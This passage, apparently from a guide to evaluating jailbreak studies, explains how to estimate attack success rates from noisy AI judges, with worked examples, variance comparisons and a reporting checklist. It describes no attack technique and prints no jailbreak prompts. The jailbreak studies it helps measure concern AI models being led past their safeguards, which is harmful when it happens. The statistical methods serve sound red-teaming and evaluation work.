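The threshold affects how precise the corrected ASR is. The invented judge from the threshold section has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.80 and 0.02 at 0.9. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, the judge scores 1,000 of them, and people label another 200 randomly chosen responses. The corrected ASR averages 10% at both thresholds, but its margin of error is 5.6 points at 0.5 and 4.0 points at 0.9. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of labels and measure the error rates on another. The corrected ASR still depends on those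 error rates holding for the new attack.

Averaging calibrated harm scores avoids the need for a threshold. But the scores have to be calibrated on the responses under test, and a change in the share of harmful responses is enough to make them miscalibrated.

Suppose a judge gives every response a score of 0.8 or 0.2. In a labelled sample where half the responses are harmful, 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones score 0.8, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. If a new attack produces only 10% harmful responses, 26% of all responses score 0.8. The average score is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36, more than three times the true ASR.

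An evaluator can apply the Rogan–Gladen idea to the average score:

true ASR = (average score − average for harmless responses) / (average for harmful responses − average for harmless responses)

In the labelled sample, the average score is 0.68 for harmful responses and 0.32 for harmless ones, so the result is (0.356 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 0.10, which is correct. This version works without calibrated scores, as long as the scores within each group stay the same.

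*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of change, which helps an evaluator choose between the Rogan–Gladen correction and averaging the judge's probability scores. In label shift, the share of harmful responses changes, but harmful and harmless responses each look the same as before. Rogan–Gladen then works and averaging fails. In covariate shift, the attack changes the mix of responses, but a given response is as likely to be harmful as before. Averaging then works if the scores match those probabilities, and Rogan–Gladen can fail. A new attack may well cause both shifts at once, and then neither method is reliable without new labels.

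Averaging can also use labelled data through a calibration curve, which gives the share of harmful responses at each score. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that a threshold discards the differences between the scores above it. Suppose half of the responses that score near 0.6 are harmful and 90% of those near 0.95 are. If the flagged responses in the labelled sample are split equally between these two scores, 70% of them are harmful. A new attack produces 100 flagged responses, 80 near 0.6 and 20 near 0.95. Applying the curve gives an estimate of 58 harmful responses, while applying the 70% rate gives 70.

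The curve has to remain valid for the new attack. In simulations, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) added increasingly large constants to a classifier's log-odds. As the constants increased, several estimation methods became less accurate, and their intervals contained the true share less often.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people can label a random sample of the responses under test, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a safer choice. The evaluator averages the judge's output over the unlabelled responses and then corrects it by the average error on the labelled ones:

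estimated ASR = judge's average on unlabelled responses + average of (human label − judge's output) on labelled responses

Suppose the judge's average harm score is 0.24 on 1,000 unlabelled responses and 0.25 on 100 labelled ones, of which people found 12% harmful. The estimated attack success rate is 0.24 + (0.12 − 0.25) = 0.11. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the labels remove the average bias. The judge's output can be a harm score, a 0 or 1, or a written rating.

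A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimated ASR = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled responses)

In the example, λ = 1 again gives 0.11, and λ = 0 gives 0.12, the rate from the human labels alone. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance. For scores, the best method fits a curve that converts the judge's score to a probability of harm, averages these probabilities over all responses, and corrects the average using the error measured on the labelled responses. In simulations where the judge's accuracy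 was 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

We can apply their variance formulas to the invented judge above, again with 10% of responses harmful, 1,000 judged responses and 200 more with human labels.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, threshold 0.5 | 5.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, threshold 0.9 | 4.0 points |
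| PPI++, threshold 0.5 | 3.3 points |
| PPI++, threshold 0.9 | 2.9 points |
| Curve with three score bands (below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9, above 0.9) | 2.8 points |

Rogan–Gladen does badly because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the ASR directly. For this judge, most of the benefit of having a score comes from moving the threshold to 0.9, and the curve adds little. A text-only judge that happened to have a good operating point would do almost as well.

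A weak judge adds little precision under any method. Chen and colleagues tested two judges on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons labelled. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 by the standard formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

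PPI requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the responses under test. Labels from an earlier attack or another target don't meet this requirement, and changing λ doesn't fix that. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

| Method | What has to stay the same | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
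| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold | Harmless responses that look more compliant, or harmful ones that look more hesitant |
| Average of calibrated scores | The probability of harm at each score | A change in the share of harm, or a target with a different style |
| PPI and PPI++ | Nothing, if the labels are a random sample of the new responses | Reusing labels from another attack or target |

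### Repeated responses and repeated judgements

All the margins so far assume independent responses. Ten responses to the same request aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests ten times each and the judge flags 20% of the responses. Treating them as 1,000 independent results gives a margin of 2.5 points. If the request completely determined the outcome, there would be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be 7.8 points.

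Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related results. When every request has the same number of responses, the evaluator can average the verdicts for each request. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by the square root of the number of requests. In Miller's examples, clustering made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. Those clusters were questions about one passage or translations of one question, but the same method works for repeated responses.

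To use this with Rogan–Gladen, the evaluator replaces r(1 − r)/n in the formula with the square of the clustered standard error. If the 200 responses in the worked example were ten for each of 20 requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same request, the margin would grow from 8 to about 17 points. The same change applies to the labelled sample if it contains several responses per request.

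Each extra response per request helps less than the one before. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and going from one to four cuts it by half. Even unlimited responses can't cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

When two attacks use the same requests, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each request and then the standard error of the mean difference. This removes the variation from some requests being easier for both attacks. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired intervals. For corrected rates, Fiedler uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test and labelled samples, recalculates the result and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In a jailbreak study, each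 redraw should keep all responses to a request together.

These corrections apply to per-response ASR. Per-request ASR needs error rates for whole requests, since false positives add up over many attempts.

The judge can also give different verdicts on the same response in different runs. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates at the same temperature and with the same number of runs as in the evaluation, the Rogan–Gladen interval already accounts for this variation. Three verdicts on one response must not count as three responses. The evaluator should combine them, for example by majority vote, and measure the error rates of the combined verdict.

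Harm scores remove the noise from sampling verdicts. When a model answers without reasoning, Miller recommends using its token probabilities instead of sampled answers, and the same applies to a judge. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that can change the quantity being measured, as the difference between the greedy and sampled ASRs shows.

Confidence intervals do not account for changes to the judge. If the judge's model version, prompt or host changes, the evaluator has to run the judge again on the labelled responses, but can keep the human labels.

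### What to report

A report of the worked example could read: "The HarmBench classifier flagged 40 of 200 responses (20%). In a labelled sample from other attacks, it flagged 263 of 270 harmful responses and 52 of 326 harmless ones. If these error rates hold for this attack, the ASR is about 5% (95% interval 0% to 13%)."

For any judge, a report should include:

- the definition of success, including how it treats partial compliance;
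- the number of requests, the number of attempts on each, and whether the ASR is per response or per request;
- the judge's exact model version, prompt, temperature and host, and the number of unreadable verdicts;
- the raw number of flagged responses;
- where the human-labelled responses came from, how the evaluator selected them, and how often the labellers agreed;
- the number of harmful and harmless responses the judge flagged in that sample, separately for each target and attack where possible;
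- the corrected ASR, the method, and an interval that states which sources of chance it covers.

For a score-based judge, it should add:

- the threshold, and the data used to choose it;
- the true- and false-positive rates at that threshold on separate labelled responses;
- the ASR at several other thresholds, or a plot of all of them;
- the scores at full precision, so that others can apply their own threshold;
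- a calibration check on responses from the target under test, if the ASR is an average of scores.

For a text-only judge, it should add:

- the exact rule that turns the judge's text into a success, such as "only a rating of 10 counts";
- the true- and false-positive rates under that rule, and at every other cut-off if the judge writes ratings or a stated confidence;
- the number of runs per response, how the evaluator combined them, and how often the verdict changed;
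- the dates of the calls;
- the judge's full outputs, so that others can apply a different rule.
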